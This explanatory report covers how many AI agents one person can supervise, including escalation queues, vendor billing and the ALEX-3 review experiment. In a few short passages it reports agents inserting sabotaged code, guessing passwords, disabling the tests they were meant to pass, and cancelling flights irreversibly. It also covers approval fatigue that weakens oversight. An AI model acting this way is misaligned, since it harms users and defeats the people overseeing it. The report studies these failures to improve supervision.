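One person may be able to supervise even fewer agents when the agents write code. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that agents generate output five to seven times faster than people can read or understand it. Someone who read all of it would have a fan-out of at most 1.2, so a single agent would take up most of their time. But agents also spend time running tests and waiting for other programs, which gives the reader time to catch up.

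In practice, many people don't read everything. One developer interviewed by Long and colleagues reads the agents' summaries instead of the code. This greatly shortens the interaction time, but the developer then relies on the agents' own account of their work. Long and colleagues also cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even with explicit warnings, 56% accepted the malicious code.

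Many agents in use also have short neglect times. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites Pan and colleagues' study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened. If a step takes half a minute and each intervention takes four minutes, those short-running systems have a fan-out of at most 2.25. With four-minute interventions, OpenAI's heaviest Codex users could keep up with the equivalent of eight agents only if each ran for 28 minutes at a time.

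### When several agents fail at once

The formula also assumes that the machines are independent, as Crandall and Cummings (2007) do in later work on teams of robots. But a firm's agents often share an AI model, instructions and the programs they connect to. If a change to one of those programs stopped all six agents in the example at once, the last would wait 20 minutes for help, or 76 minutes if there were 20 agents.

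Sometimes a single repair gets every agent working again, and a shared fault is then easier to handle than six separate ones. But if the shared fault is silent, each agent keeps producing bad work until someone notices. All of that work then has to be found and corrected, and there is more of it when one supervisor has more agents.

Agents can also interfere with each other's work. Eleven of the 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed divided their work so that agents would not change each other's output. One found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another. In such cases, each additional agent increases the interaction time of the others, so the formula overestimates how many agents one person can supervise.

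### How many agents do people choose to run?

The same 14 developers, all at Microsoft's research organisation, had extensive experience of running several agents at once. Most ran two to four at a time, and eight said three was typical. The most they had ever run at once ranged from three to eight, although one also described handing small, separate jobs to 20 agents in the cloud. All 14 found that coordinating and monitoring agents took effort. Some discovered that an agent had been waiting for them to answer a question.

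Long and colleagues then built a dashboard that shows what each agent is doing and which ones need attention. Sixteen developers did short coding tasks with and without the dashboard. With it, they finished work at a 63% higher rate and ran one more agent at their busiest moment. They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The dashboard made it easier to see which agent needed help, but not to judge whether its code was right.

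The participants chose how many agents to run, so the study can't show how the number affects supervision. A better experiment would randomly assign each person two, five or ten agents, plant the same share of errors in each agent's work and compare the share they catch. No such experiment with AI agents appears to exist. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), four agents compete for answers from a script that stands in for a person, always answers correctly and never gets tired or distracted.

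### Mental fatigue

Researchers from Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the University of California, Riverside surveyed 1,488 full-time American workers about their AI use for a study in the *Harvard Business Review*. Of those who used AI, 14% said they had experienced the mental fatigue the researchers call "brain fry". Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that people who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk.

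Workers whose AI use required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload, according to Fortune (2026). Some described a "fog" or "buzzing" that forced them to step away from their computers, and others said they made more small mistakes. A supervisor's mistakes could include missing an agent's errors.

The survey does not show that supervising agents causes the fatigue, because people in demanding jobs may also oversee the most AI. It is also unclear how far the results apply to agents. The CHRO Association, a group for heads of human resources, describes oversight as direct monitoring, such as watching several agents. Fortune's example of high oversight is reading and interpreting text from a language model, and its example of low oversight is an agent doing administrative tasks. Handing over a routine task may therefore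 be more restful than monitoring many agents.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how supervision can deteriorate when agents produce more than people can review, a condition it calls "oversight saturation". Repeated requests for approval wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex. Reviewers can approve this way for a long time before a serious error gets through, so the absence of serious errors is weak evidence that a supervisor is keeping up.

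One remedy BCG suggests, according to Allwork.Space's *Treating AI Like A Coworker May Be Making Employees Less Accountable* (2026), is to group work with AI into one part of the day. That should suit a supervisor who reviews finished work in batches, but it is much harder for one whose agents stop at unpredictable times and sit idle until they get an answer.

### Waymo's remote assistants

Driverless taxis are the best-documented case of a few people helping a large number of machines. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that on 17 February the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. The fleet was providing more than 400,000 rides a week, or roughly 34 rides for each hour an assistant was on duty.

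The assistants give advice when a car's software is uncertain what to do and sends them a specific question. The software can use the advice or reject it. The assistants do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. A separate team in the United States deals with emergency services and the aftermath of collisions. Staff could move a stopped car remotely in rare circumstances, but Waymo told Congress that they had never done so on American roads, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

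If each question took one minute to answer, the fan-out formula implies that an assistant could handle 43 cars only when each car ran for an average of 42 minutes between questions. Keeping assistants busy less than 70% of the time would require about an hour between questions. Senator Edward Markey asked Waymo and six other companies how often their staff intervene, but none disclosed it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The number of active cars per assistant is probably below 43, because that figure counts all 3,000 of Waymo's vehicles and Waymo did not disclose how many are on the road at once.

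Using Waymo's ratio for office agents would be a mistake. Waymo's assistants do only part of a supervisor's job, because they answer questions but do not check the driving. This works because the cars can usually detect when they need help, and because passengers and other drivers notice when a car stops in traffic or hits something. An office agent that misreads a contract may not ask for help, and its mistake may go unnoticed for months.

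A firm therefore needs to know how many agents' questions one person can answer and how much of the agents' work that person can check. In the earlier cost model, each agent completes 400 tasks a month and gets 3% of them wrong, so 43 agents would make 516 errors. A supervisor who spent the whole month checking could review 2,000 of their 17,200 tasks and would catch about 36 of the errors, or 7%. If the agents seldom asked for help, the same person might have no trouble answering all their questions.

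## When does an agent hand a case to a person?

Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI agent for a $600 refund, but the agent can approve only up to $500. The limit triggers an escalation, in which the agent passes the case to a human. The agent writes a summary, and the case waits in a queue until an employee is free to decide. The employee may then finish the case or return it to the agent, which pays the refund and tells the customer. Any stage can fail, but the trigger matters most for staffing because it determines how many cases join the queue.

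### What sets off an escalation

The simplest trigger is a customer's request for a person, whether or not the law entitles them to one. This trigger fails when a customer gives up without asking or doesn't realise that the agent's answer was wrong.

A fixed rule sends a case to a person when it involves a certain topic or amount, as in the refund example. The rule's effects are easy to predict, but it covers only the problems its designers foresaw. A $500 limit would not stop an agent from paying ten wrong refunds of $50.

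Some fixed handoff rules are based on the software's price rather than risk. Atlassian's *Manage usage for AI agent resolutions* gives a default limit of 25,000 pay-as-you-go resolutions a month for the company's customer-service agent. Beyond that limit, the agent stops resolving questions and creates requests for staff instead. An agent that resolves 1,000 cases a day would reach the limit after 25 days. Employees would then receive all 1,000 daily cases until the month ended or an administrator raised the limit. Administrators get alerts at 80% and 100% of a limit, according to Nordqvist.

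An agent can also escalate a case when its confidence is low, as in the clinical audits described earlier. This works only if the agent is less confident when it is wrong. Chatrath and colleagues found that Google's Gemini models stated 100% confidence in up to 73% of cases. No confidence threshold could separate the mistakes among those cases from the correct answers.

An approval gate makes the agent wait for permission before a particular action, such as a payment. Tired reviewers may approve out of habit, and the agent sits idle until they respond. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed set of rules for how agents and people work together, describes a compromise. An agent that is unsure which of two orders a customer wants to cancel asks an employee a short multiple-choice question, and acts on a default answer if nobody replies in time. If employees are slow to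 reply, however, the agent may end up making many of these decisions itself.

A second model can monitor the agent and alert a person to possible problems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a glucose-management system in which a safety program sends any recommendation it scores below 0.7 for confidence to another agent, which can pass the case on to a clinician. Even a monitor that can detect errors the agent misses may flag them too late.

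Finally, reviewers can check a random sample of finished work, including cases where nobody suspected a problem. Sampling is a good way to estimate the error rate but a poor way to find individual mistakes. If 50 agents finish 570 cases an hour without human help and 3% are wrong, they make about 17 mistakes an hour. A reviewer who samples 1% of the cases and catches 60% of the mistakes in them would find about one mistake every ten hours.

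### Early and late escalations at Alibaba

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared several triggers in a field experiment on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned 302 customer-service workers to supervise an agent that handled standard requests, while 345 others worked without it. A monitoring algorithm escalated chats when they were beyond the agent's ability or the customer seemed frustrated. Workers could also step in on their own initiative.

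The table compares the agent's chats with similar chats that humans handled from the start.

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Customers who returned with the same issue within a week | Average rating out of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm escalated a request beyond the agent's ability | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Algorithm escalated a frustrated customer | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | 6 points more | 0.93 lower |
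| Worker stepped in first | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | 3.2 points fewer (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |
| No escalation | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | No clear difference | 0.86 lower |

Humans took over almost two-thirds of the agent's chats. They dealt well with requests beyond the agent's ability, but much less well with frustrated customers. The algorithm usually escalated frustrated customers late in the chat. The workers who took over these chats replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and did less to find a solution, though they showed as much empathy as in other escalations. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers made less effort because they saw little hope of recovery.

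Stepping in earlier may help, but the comparison doesn't prove it. The researchers matched chats on twelve characteristics of the chat, customer and worker but could not match them on how angry the customer would become, so some of the chats where workers stepped in late may have been harder from the start.

The low ratings for chats that were never escalated show how much dissatisfaction the triggers missed. Customers who gave these ratings were no more likely to return with the same problem, so Wang and colleagues suspect that these customers disliked how the agent communicated more than the solutions it offered.

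### What the human receives

An employee who takes over a case needs to know what the customer wanted and what the agent has already done. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends passing on the original request word for word, the reason for the escalation with supporting evidence, and suggested next steps. The agent should clearly label these steps as suggestions, so the employee doesn't mistake them for decisions.

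In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a form with fields for much of this information, including what the agent had tried and what help it needed. A language model assessed the completed forms and found that the agents almost always named the problem and the help required, but 35.7% of the forms described the agent's progress and checks only partly. In those cases, the employee would have to work out which parts were finished and tested before continuing.

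### How many people the queue needs

Suppose 50 agents each take 12 cases an hour and escalate 5% of them. That makes 30 escalations an hour, and if each takes ten minutes, they create five hours of work every hour. Five people could keep up only if escalations arrived at regular intervals and each took exactly ten minutes. In practice, several will sometimes arrive together, and employees cannot use the time they spent idle earlier to catch up.

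Call centres estimate the resulting waits with a formula called Erlang C. If A is the workload in full-time people, N the number of staff and T the average handling time, then:

X = (A^N / N!) × N / (N − A)

chance of waiting = X / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + A^(N−1)/(N−1)! + X)

mean wait = chance of waiting × T / (N − A)

When there is enough work to occupy five people and six are on staff, a case has a 59% chance of having to wait. The spare capacity is only one person, so the last fraction in the formula is ten minutes and the mean wait is 5.9 minutes. With eight staff, the chance of waiting falls to 17% and the fraction to 3.3 minutes, so the mean wait is 33 seconds.

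If the agents escalate 10% of cases instead of 5%, the workload doubles to ten full-time people:

| Staff | Mean wait at 5% escalation | Mean wait at 10% escalation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.9 minutes | No stable wait: the queue grows by 24 cases an hour |
| 8 | 33 seconds | No stable wait: the queue grows by 12 cases an hour |
| 11 | Under 2 seconds | 6.8 minutes |
| 14 | Under 1 second | 26 seconds |

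If the share of cases handed to a person rose from 5% to 10%, a team of eight that had been coping comfortably would have about 96 cases waiting after an eight-hour shift. The firm would need 14 people to get the mean wait back to about half a minute. That is less than double the original team because a larger team absorbs random peaks more easily.

At the 65% escalation rate in Alibaba's experiment, the same 50 agents would generate work for 65 people. That number would be lower if each person handled about three chats at once, as Alibaba's workers did, and Alibaba's agent dates from 2024. Still, a firm that sets its staffing before it knows the escalation rate could be wrong by a factor of ten.

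Longer handling times have a similar effect. If poor summaries add two minutes to each case, the wait with eight staff rises from 33 seconds to just over two minutes, and six staff can no longer keep up. A slow queue also affects the default answers in CHAP. If agents wait five minutes for a reply, 36% of questions would still be in the queue after five minutes with six staff, compared with 4% with eight.

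Assigning agents to particular supervisors also makes waits longer. If ten supervisors work in pairs, each with its own group of ten agents, the mean wait is 3.3 minutes, compared with about four seconds if all ten supervisors share one queue. With a shared queue, the supervisors would know each agent less well, which may matter more in specialised work than in customer service.

Erlang C assumes that nobody gives up while waiting. Like the fan-out formula, it also does not account for faults that affect many agents at once. If a faulty update makes each of the 50 agents escalate one extra case at the same moment, eight people need almost three hours to clear the backlog while handling the usual 30 cases an hour. A firm could pause new cases, but it would need to recognise the common cause quickly.

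### Decisions and returns

The employee can answer the agent's question and return the case, or take it over. Alibaba's workers always took over. Taking over avoids the risk that the agent misunderstands the decision, but it uses more of the employee's time. In CHAP's example of the two orders, the agent finishes the task once it has an answer, and the system records both the question and the answer.

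That record can reduce later escalations. CHAP treats frequent refusals by agents as a possible sign of missing tools, incomplete information or unclear policies. If half of the 30 hourly cases in the queueing example involve the same question, a clear rule for it would cut the workload from five people to two and a half.

A case can also get lost when the employee handling it finishes work for the day. Under CHAP, the employee proposes a handover that lists the current status, the next action and any obstacles. The employee stays responsible for the case until a colleague accepts the handover.

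How employees are paid could also affect their decisions. Alibaba's workers received a quality bonus for chats that only humans could handle, but apparently only a flat rate for standard ones, so they earned nothing extra for taking care with a chat the agent had escalated. This doesn't explain why frustrated customers fared worst, since the flat rate applied to every kind of escalation.

### When does a vendor count a case as resolved?

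If a customer gives up without asking for a human, a vendor that charges per resolution has to decide whether the agent succeeded. Intercom, Zendesk and Atlassian make that decision differently.

| | Intercom | Zendesk | Atlassian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $0.99 per chat or email | Draws on an allowance | $1.00, or as little as $0.85 in bulk |
| Customer goes silent after an answer | Counts as resolved | A language model decides after 72 hours | A language model decides after 24 hours |
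| Customer returns later | Cancels the charge if it is the same conversation | A follow-up within 72 hours prevents a charge | The original decision stands |
| What the buyer can check | Each billed conversation | Each billed ticket | Monthly usage, with disputes going to support |

Intercom uses the simplest test and runs the greatest risk of charging for failures. As an exception, it does not charge when a customer doesn't reply to a clarifying question from Fin. But it still charges when an employee steps in to correct a wrong answer, unless the customer had already asked for more help.

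Intercom once told customers that a colleague's reply would prevent the charge, but later corrected itself in the forum discussion *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*. The user who started the discussion, bosbeest, asked why anyone would join the chat except to solve the customer's issue.

Under Atlassian's *Service Collection Pricing & Licensing*, buyers pay nothing if a customer abandons a conversation before the problem is solved. Atlassian's own model determines whether that happened, and the result is permanent. A customer who returns with the same problem has to start a new conversation, so the buyer could presumably pay twice if the model classifies both conversations as successes.

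Zendesk calls a conversation that passes its model's check a "verified resolution". It has criticised rivals for counting conversations that end with the problem unsolved. Yet since May 2026 its own headline automation rate has included "contained" resolutions, in which the customer asked for nothing more but the conversation failed the check. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) warns buyers that the rate may rise as a result. If 400 of 1,000 conversations are verified and 200 are contained, the reported rate goes from 40% to 60% with no change in the agent's work. A manager who uses the higher rate to plan staffing could cut too many people.

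In all three cases the vendor does the counting, so the buyer has to check it. Intercom's reports separate resolutions that customers confirmed from those it assumed, so buyers can check the assumed ones first. In May, Zendesk (2026) added a table of the tickets behind each bill. These tools help only if somebody reads a sample of the conversations and decides independently whether the agent solved the problem.

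In a comment under Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions*, which predates the current rules, a customer reported doing such a check on 100 tickets and finding that about 30% were not really automated resolutions. The customer added that its staff might take more than 72 hours to reply in busy seasons. An understaffed queue could therefore make unanswered requests look like successes for the agent.

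The contract may limit what a buyer can do about past charges. Under terms introduced in October, Atlassian (2026) enables usage beyond the allowance by default and excludes that usage from its usual return policy. Buyers can set a lower limit but then risk the sudden flood of cases described above.

### Sellers paid by resolution and by seat

Suppose the escalation rate in the queueing example rises from 5% to 10%. Over a 160-hour month, the agents resolve 4,800 fewer cases, and a vendor paid $1 per resolution loses $4,800. To keep the wait at about half a minute, the buyer needs six more employees, who cost $36,000 at the worker's salary in the earlier cost model.

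A vendor that sells software seats for those six employees would gain from the change. Aissist, a competitor of Zendesk, says Zendesk's Suite Professional plan costs $115 per seat per month, so six seats would bring in $690 a month. That is a weak reason to welcome escalations, but a vendor paid only by the seat also loses no resolution fee if its agent does badly.

A resolution fee is a weaker incentive to solve customers' problems when the contract treats a customer's silence as a resolution. GoDaddy's *How AI Agent Resolutions Are Counted and Billed* defines a resolution as any conversation that the agent handles without escalating it, so a conversation that a customer abandons in frustration could count as one.

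Many vendors charge for both human users' seats and agents' resolutions. Aissist reports that GoDaddy bases the number of included resolutions on the buyer's seats for human users, and that Zendesk's allowance is worth $2 to $10 per seat per month. At $10 per seat, if a firm replaced half of its 20 support staff with an agent, its monthly allowance would fall from $200 to $100 while the agent took on more work.

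Intercom's incentive is different in sales, where it earns about ten times as much when Fin passes somebody on, even if the lead wastes the salesperson's time. It charges $9.99 when Fin classifies a potential customer as meeting the buyer's criteria and, for example, books a call with the sales team, but $0.99 when Fin rejects the person.

### Do agents know when they need help?

Benchmarks from 2026 suggest that agents often fail to ask for help, though some of the failures are easy to reduce. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five essential pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. Agents could ask a simulated human, which answered only questions about the missing or unclear information. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks at least once in three attempts when it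 had all the information from the start, but only 39.3% when it had to ask. Its score on the programming tasks fell from 69.1% to 9.4%.

These drops are so large partly because one unresolved gap is enough to fail a task, so the share of gaps an agent asked about is more informative. On the database tasks, Opus asked about 61% of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex about 14%. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about almost as many as Opus, but only 36% of its questions were relevant, compared with 54% for Opus. That works out to roughly six questions per task for Gemini, four for Opus and one for Codex. Codex would give human helpers the least work, but only because it so often guessed instead of asking.

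Agents also need to ask at the right time. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each pair the agent should act, and in the other a single change means it should refuse or ask for clarification. A model gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 models scored below 50%. A model's skill at completing tasks did not reliably predict how well it held back when it should.

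Some agents noticed the problem only after doing something irreversible. Liu and colleagues describe agents that cancelled a traveller's flight, found no suitable replacement and only then reported the difficulty. The employee who takes over at that point has a harder problem than the original request. Requiring a person's approval before the cancellation would have prevented this, if the reviewer had checked for another seat.

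In other cases the agent has enough evidence that it needs help but continues anyway. Chen and colleagues put obstacles in the way of coding agents, such as files they had no permission to change. When only outside help could restore progress, the agent gathered enough evidence to show this in 98.6% of runs. The evidence was typically complete after seven or eight steps, yet in 33.5% of the runs the agent continued to the 80-step limit. In a few runs, it tried to guess passwords or disabled the tests it was supposed to pass.

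Giving the agents a tool for escalating to a human, with instructions on when to use it, reduced the share of runs that hit the limit from 34.0% to 6.7%. Unsafe attempts after the evidence was complete fell from 3.89% to 0.68% of runs. Qwen3-Coder-30B hardly ever used the tool. For that model, an external monitor that prompted it to review its remaining work was more effective, and its success rate once the obstacle was gone rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. The escalation tool caused a few agents to escalate temporary faults that another attempt would have fixed.

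Changing an agent's model can change how many people are needed to supervise it. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) estimated how high different models' own estimates of their accuracy must be before they act without help. The threshold differed by 38 percentage points between OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and the larger GPT-5-mini, and by 25 points between two sizes of Qwen3.5. Neither a model's size nor its design predicted its threshold. A firm that switches to a newer or cheaper model could therefore see its escalation rate double, or fall because the agent guesses more.

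The models in these tests are older than the best ones on sale in December 2026, so current agents may do better. Trinh and colleagues also found that a smaller model asked better questions and completed more tasks after they trained it with rewards for asking relevant questions and finding the gaps. The gains carried over between database work and programming.

### Testing an agent together with its reviewers

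READY, the method that Chatrath and colleagues used for the clinical audits, tests the agent and the human review as one system. It looks for the cheapest escalation rule that meets the firm's reliability target. When agents escalate on low confidence, the calculation is:

reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted cases + share reviewed × accuracy after review

At Claude Sonnet 5's review rate of 29.6%, a firm with 1,000 cases would accept 704 without review, of which about 590 would be right. Reviewers would see the other 296 and get about 266 right at the assumed accuracy of 90%. Together, the agent and reviewers would therefore get about 856 cases right, or 85.6%.

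GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, needed human review of only 10.9% of cases and reached 76.2% reliability, just above the target of 76%. It still failed because, with 375 test cases, its true reliability could plausibly have been as low as 72.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed only by sending every case to a human, because it stated just five levels of confidence and no lower threshold met the target.

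The share of cases that need human review rises quickly with the accuracy target. At a target of 85%, every system needed humans to review more than 90% of cases. This is partly because of how accurate the reviewers were assumed to be, since a system whose reviewers are right 90% of the time cannot exceed 90% accuracy by sending them more cases.

READY measures the burden on reviewers as the share of cases they receive and the cost of reviewing them. A firm would still need a queueing calculation to find out how long those cases wait. It would also have to repeat the test after any major change to the agent, its tools or the kind of cases it handles.

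The method also gives the minimum share of cases reviewers must get right for each model to pass, which is 67.7% for Sonnet 5, 80.5% for GPT-5.4 and 89.0% for GPT-5.6-Luna. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study of a web-browsing agent, people with the improved display judged 77% of answers correctly. With reviewers that accurate, only Sonnet 5 of the three would pass. Clinical reviewers might do better, but they would have to find the right answer as well as recognise a wrong one.

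## Does supervision weaken when an agent is treated as an employee?

Giving an AI agent a name and a job title may change how carefully people check its work. Emma Wiles of Boston University and three researchers at BCG's research institute gave several hundred managers documents with the same errors, but told them different things about who had drafted the documents. On average, the description made no clear difference. But among managers whose firms already list AI agents on an organisation chart, those who thought an AI employee had drafted the documents found fewer errors than those who thought they had used an AI tool.

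### The ALEX-3 experiment

For *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources (HR) and finance. Of these, 31% said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their firm lists AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts.

About a week later, 857 of the managers returned for the experiment. The researchers excluded 44 who failed an attention check, which left 813. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. HR managers saw job descriptions and finance managers saw budgets. The researchers randomly gave each manager one of three descriptions of the drafter:

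- **AI tool:** the manager had drafted the documents with a tool they had recently started using.
- **AI employee:** ALEX-3 had drafted them. It had joined the manager's team as a direct report six months earlier and appeared on the department's organisation chart.
- **Human employee:** Alex had drafted them. Alex had the same six months on the team and the same place on the chart, and was a recent hire from a similar role at another company.

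The main measure was a score from 0 to 1, called F1, which rewards managers for finding errors and penalises them for flagging text that was correct. If P is the share of a manager's flags that were real errors, and C is the share of the errors that the manager found (the catch rate), then:

F1 = 2PC / (P + C)

For example, a manager might flag ten passages in documents that contain 20 errors. If seven of the flags are right, P is 0.7, C is 0.35 and the score is 0.47.

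Managers also said whether they wanted somebody else to review the documents. Almost all did when the request carried no reward or penalty, so the researchers asked again with reward tickets at stake. Managers who requested another reviewer gained three tickets if they had found fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had found more than half. Managers also divided responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system and the firm's leaders.

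### Fewer errors found, more second opinions

The table compares the AI employee with the AI tool. The last column is the average for the tool plus the estimated effect of the ALEX-3 description.

| Measure | Effect on all managers | Firms with agents on their charts: tool | Firms with agents on their charts: ALEX-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review score (F1) | −0.003 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Share of errors found | −0.3 points | 37% | 30% |
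| Asked for another reviewer when there was a stake | +2.2 points | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility managers gave themselves | −1.5 points | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility they gave the AI | +3.1 points | 19% | 27% |

None of the effects on all managers is statistically significant at the 5% level, but at firms with agents on their charts, the differences are large enough to matter. If the catch rate in the earlier cost model fell from 37% to 30%, a supervisor would catch 18 errors a month instead of 22. Hiring a supervisor for $9,000 would then be worthwhile only if a missed error cost at least about $500, up from about $405.

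Wiles thinks people regard a tool's output as their own work and an employee's output as somebody else's. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, she compares this to naming a spreadsheet Steve, whose user might eventually believe that Steve had made the mistake. She adds that managers tend to assume their firm wouldn't have given them a bad AI employee. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass describes a real firm with an agent called Kevin, where people respond to errors by asking why Kevin made them.

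The extra requests for another reviewer are less worrying than the missed errors. The average manager found fewer than half of the errors, so asking for help was often the right choice. At firms with agents on their organization charts, the ALEX-3 description raised the share of managers who made the right choice by about 17 percentage points.

The experiment did not measure how many errors a second reviewer would have found. If that person found 37% of the remaining errors, the two reviews together would catch about 49% of the errors, whether the manager thought the drafter was a tool or ALEX-3. But 72 in 100 managers would use a colleague's time if they thought the drafter was ALEX-3, compared with 50 in 100 if they thought it was a tool. If the second reviewer also checked ALEX-3's work less carefully and found only 30% of the remaining errors, the total caught in its work would fall to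 45%.

### How reliable is the subgroup result?

The result depends on a small number of people. If 23% of the managers in the experiment worked at firms with agents on their charts, as in the survey, there were about 60 in each group. The 22-point rise in requests for another reviewer would then be about 13 people. The review score covers even fewer, because 100 of the 813 managers have no score. The researchers could not score anyone who flagged nothing, so the score may leave out some of the least careful reviewers.

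The researchers tested whether the effect of the ALEX-3 description differed between firms with and without agents on their charts. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap in scores as large as the one they found about 3% of the time. The figure is about 0.4% for requests for another reviewer, and roughly 6% and 8% for the two shifts in responsibility. These figures do not account for the number of outcomes tested. The experiment's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists five kinds of outcome. A strict correction for five tests would require a figure below 1%, and only the result for requests for another reviewer meets that threshold.

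The researchers registered the experiment three days before it began. The public part of the registration does not mention comparing firms with and without agents on their charts, and the detailed analysis plan is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether the researchers planned this comparison before seeing the results. They did ask about the charts in the survey, before the experiment, and they had a reason to expect a difference, because "AI employee" may sound more credible to someone whose firm already has one.

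Managers at firms with agents on their charts also tend to be more junior than other managers, and more of them work at very large firms. They were about twice as likely as others to say that their organisation presents AI as a teammate (51% against 24%), but also twice as likely to say that it discourages AI use (18% against 9%). Some of them may simply agree with whatever they are asked. Wiles and colleagues checked whether daily AI use, working in the technology industry or working at a large firm could explain the result, and found no similar pattern for any of the three. They did not report the same check for seniority.

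Accounts of the experiment often leave out these limits. Fortune (2026) reported that managers found fewer errors in ALEX-3's work, as if this were true of all the managers. In *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, published in *Harvard Business Review*, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026) reported that managers found 18% fewer errors, and BCG's summary of the article does not mention the subgroup.

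The detailed results above come from a draft dated 13 March 2026, which the researchers marked as preliminary. The draft's 16% is the fall in the review score, from 0.44 to 0.37. The share of errors found fell 7.1 percentage points from 37%, a relative drop of about 19%, so the 18% may be a version of that figure. HCAMag reports that a later version, published in July with the subtitle *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*, still gives about 16%.

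### A new tool and an established employee

The descriptions differed in more than the word "employee". The tool was new to the manager, but ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, long enough for a manager to assume that someone would have noticed poor work. Managers who read about the tool were also told that they had drafted the documents with it, while those who read about ALEX-3 were told that it had drafted them itself. Either difference could lead to a lighter review.

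The human employee, Alex, helps to test these explanations because Alex had also drafted the documents after six months as a direct report. Managers at firms with agents on their charts scored about 5 points higher with Alex than with the tool. If drafting the documents and six months as a direct report were enough to make these managers check less carefully, they should have done so with Alex too. The result makes it less likely that they relax their checks for any established member of the team.

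This test does not settle the question, because the description also called Alex a recent hire, which may have made managers more cautious. Managers may also assume that six months of use shows more about software than six months of employment shows about a person. A fairer test would compare ALEX-3 with a tool that the manager had used for six months.

At firms with agents on their charts, managers were about 14 points less likely to request another reviewer for Alex's work than for the tool's. With only about 60 managers in each group, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The 22-point rise for ALEX-3 is harder to attribute to chance, but the true effect could be much smaller.

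Krass and HCAMag both report that managers reviewed the human's work most carefully. The results from firms with agents on their org charts suggest this, but across all managers, the average scores for the human and the tool were almost identical.

Wiles and colleagues also repeated their main test with the human employee as the baseline and found the same gap between the two kinds of firm, 8.4 points on the review score. This adds no evidence, because changing the baseline in their statistical model cannot change the gap.

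### Giving an agent a job without giving it the blame

A manager who feels less responsible for an agent's mistake may still get the blame for it. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) finds that pairing an employee with AI can lead people to hold the employee mainly responsible, even when that is unwarranted. This is compatible with the ALEX-3 experiment, because managers there judged their own responsibility. If both findings hold, treating an agent as an employee could make its manager less careful without protecting the manager from blame.

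Fuller (2026) seems to give the opposite advice in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, also published in *Harvard Business Review*. He recommends treating agents more like employees, with defined roles, clear boundaries, explicit accountability and regular evaluation. He expects this to build trust and help people decide which work to give to machines.

The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because Wiles and colleagues also want firms to name a person responsible for each agent and to set minimum standards for reviewing important decisions. A firm could follow both sets of advice by giving an agent a written role and regular evaluations, but no human name or place on the organisation chart.

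The experiment does not show whether naming a responsible person would restore careful review, because no group of managers was told that someone would be held responsible for ALEX-3's errors. Recording a name may not be enough, as the sponsors in Microsoft's system show.

Treating an agent as an employee had few benefits in the experiment. Managers who read about ALEX-3 were about 11 points more likely than those who read about the tool to say they would be comfortable managing an AI employee. But they were no more eager to adopt AI or to spend time learning to work with it.

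### Approving out of habit

The experiment lasted 20 minutes, so the managers had no time to get used to ALEX-3. People who work with an agent every day may check it less over time (automation complacency), whether or not their firm calls it an employee. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, describes a related problem called "approval fatigue", in which users approve so many of an agent's requests for permission that they stop paying close attention to them.

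Suppose an agent asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful. A harmful request arrives about once every 20 working days. If reading a request properly takes 30 seconds, the user spends more than eight hours reading requests for each harmful one. Someone who stops reading them saves 25 minutes a day and will probably see no bad consequences for weeks.

Checking less can be a reasonable choice for a worker. *Delegation and Verification under AI*, a theoretical paper, models workers who have no psychological biases and decide for themselves how much to check. It finds that a tiny difference in how well two workers can check may lead them to behave in completely different ways.

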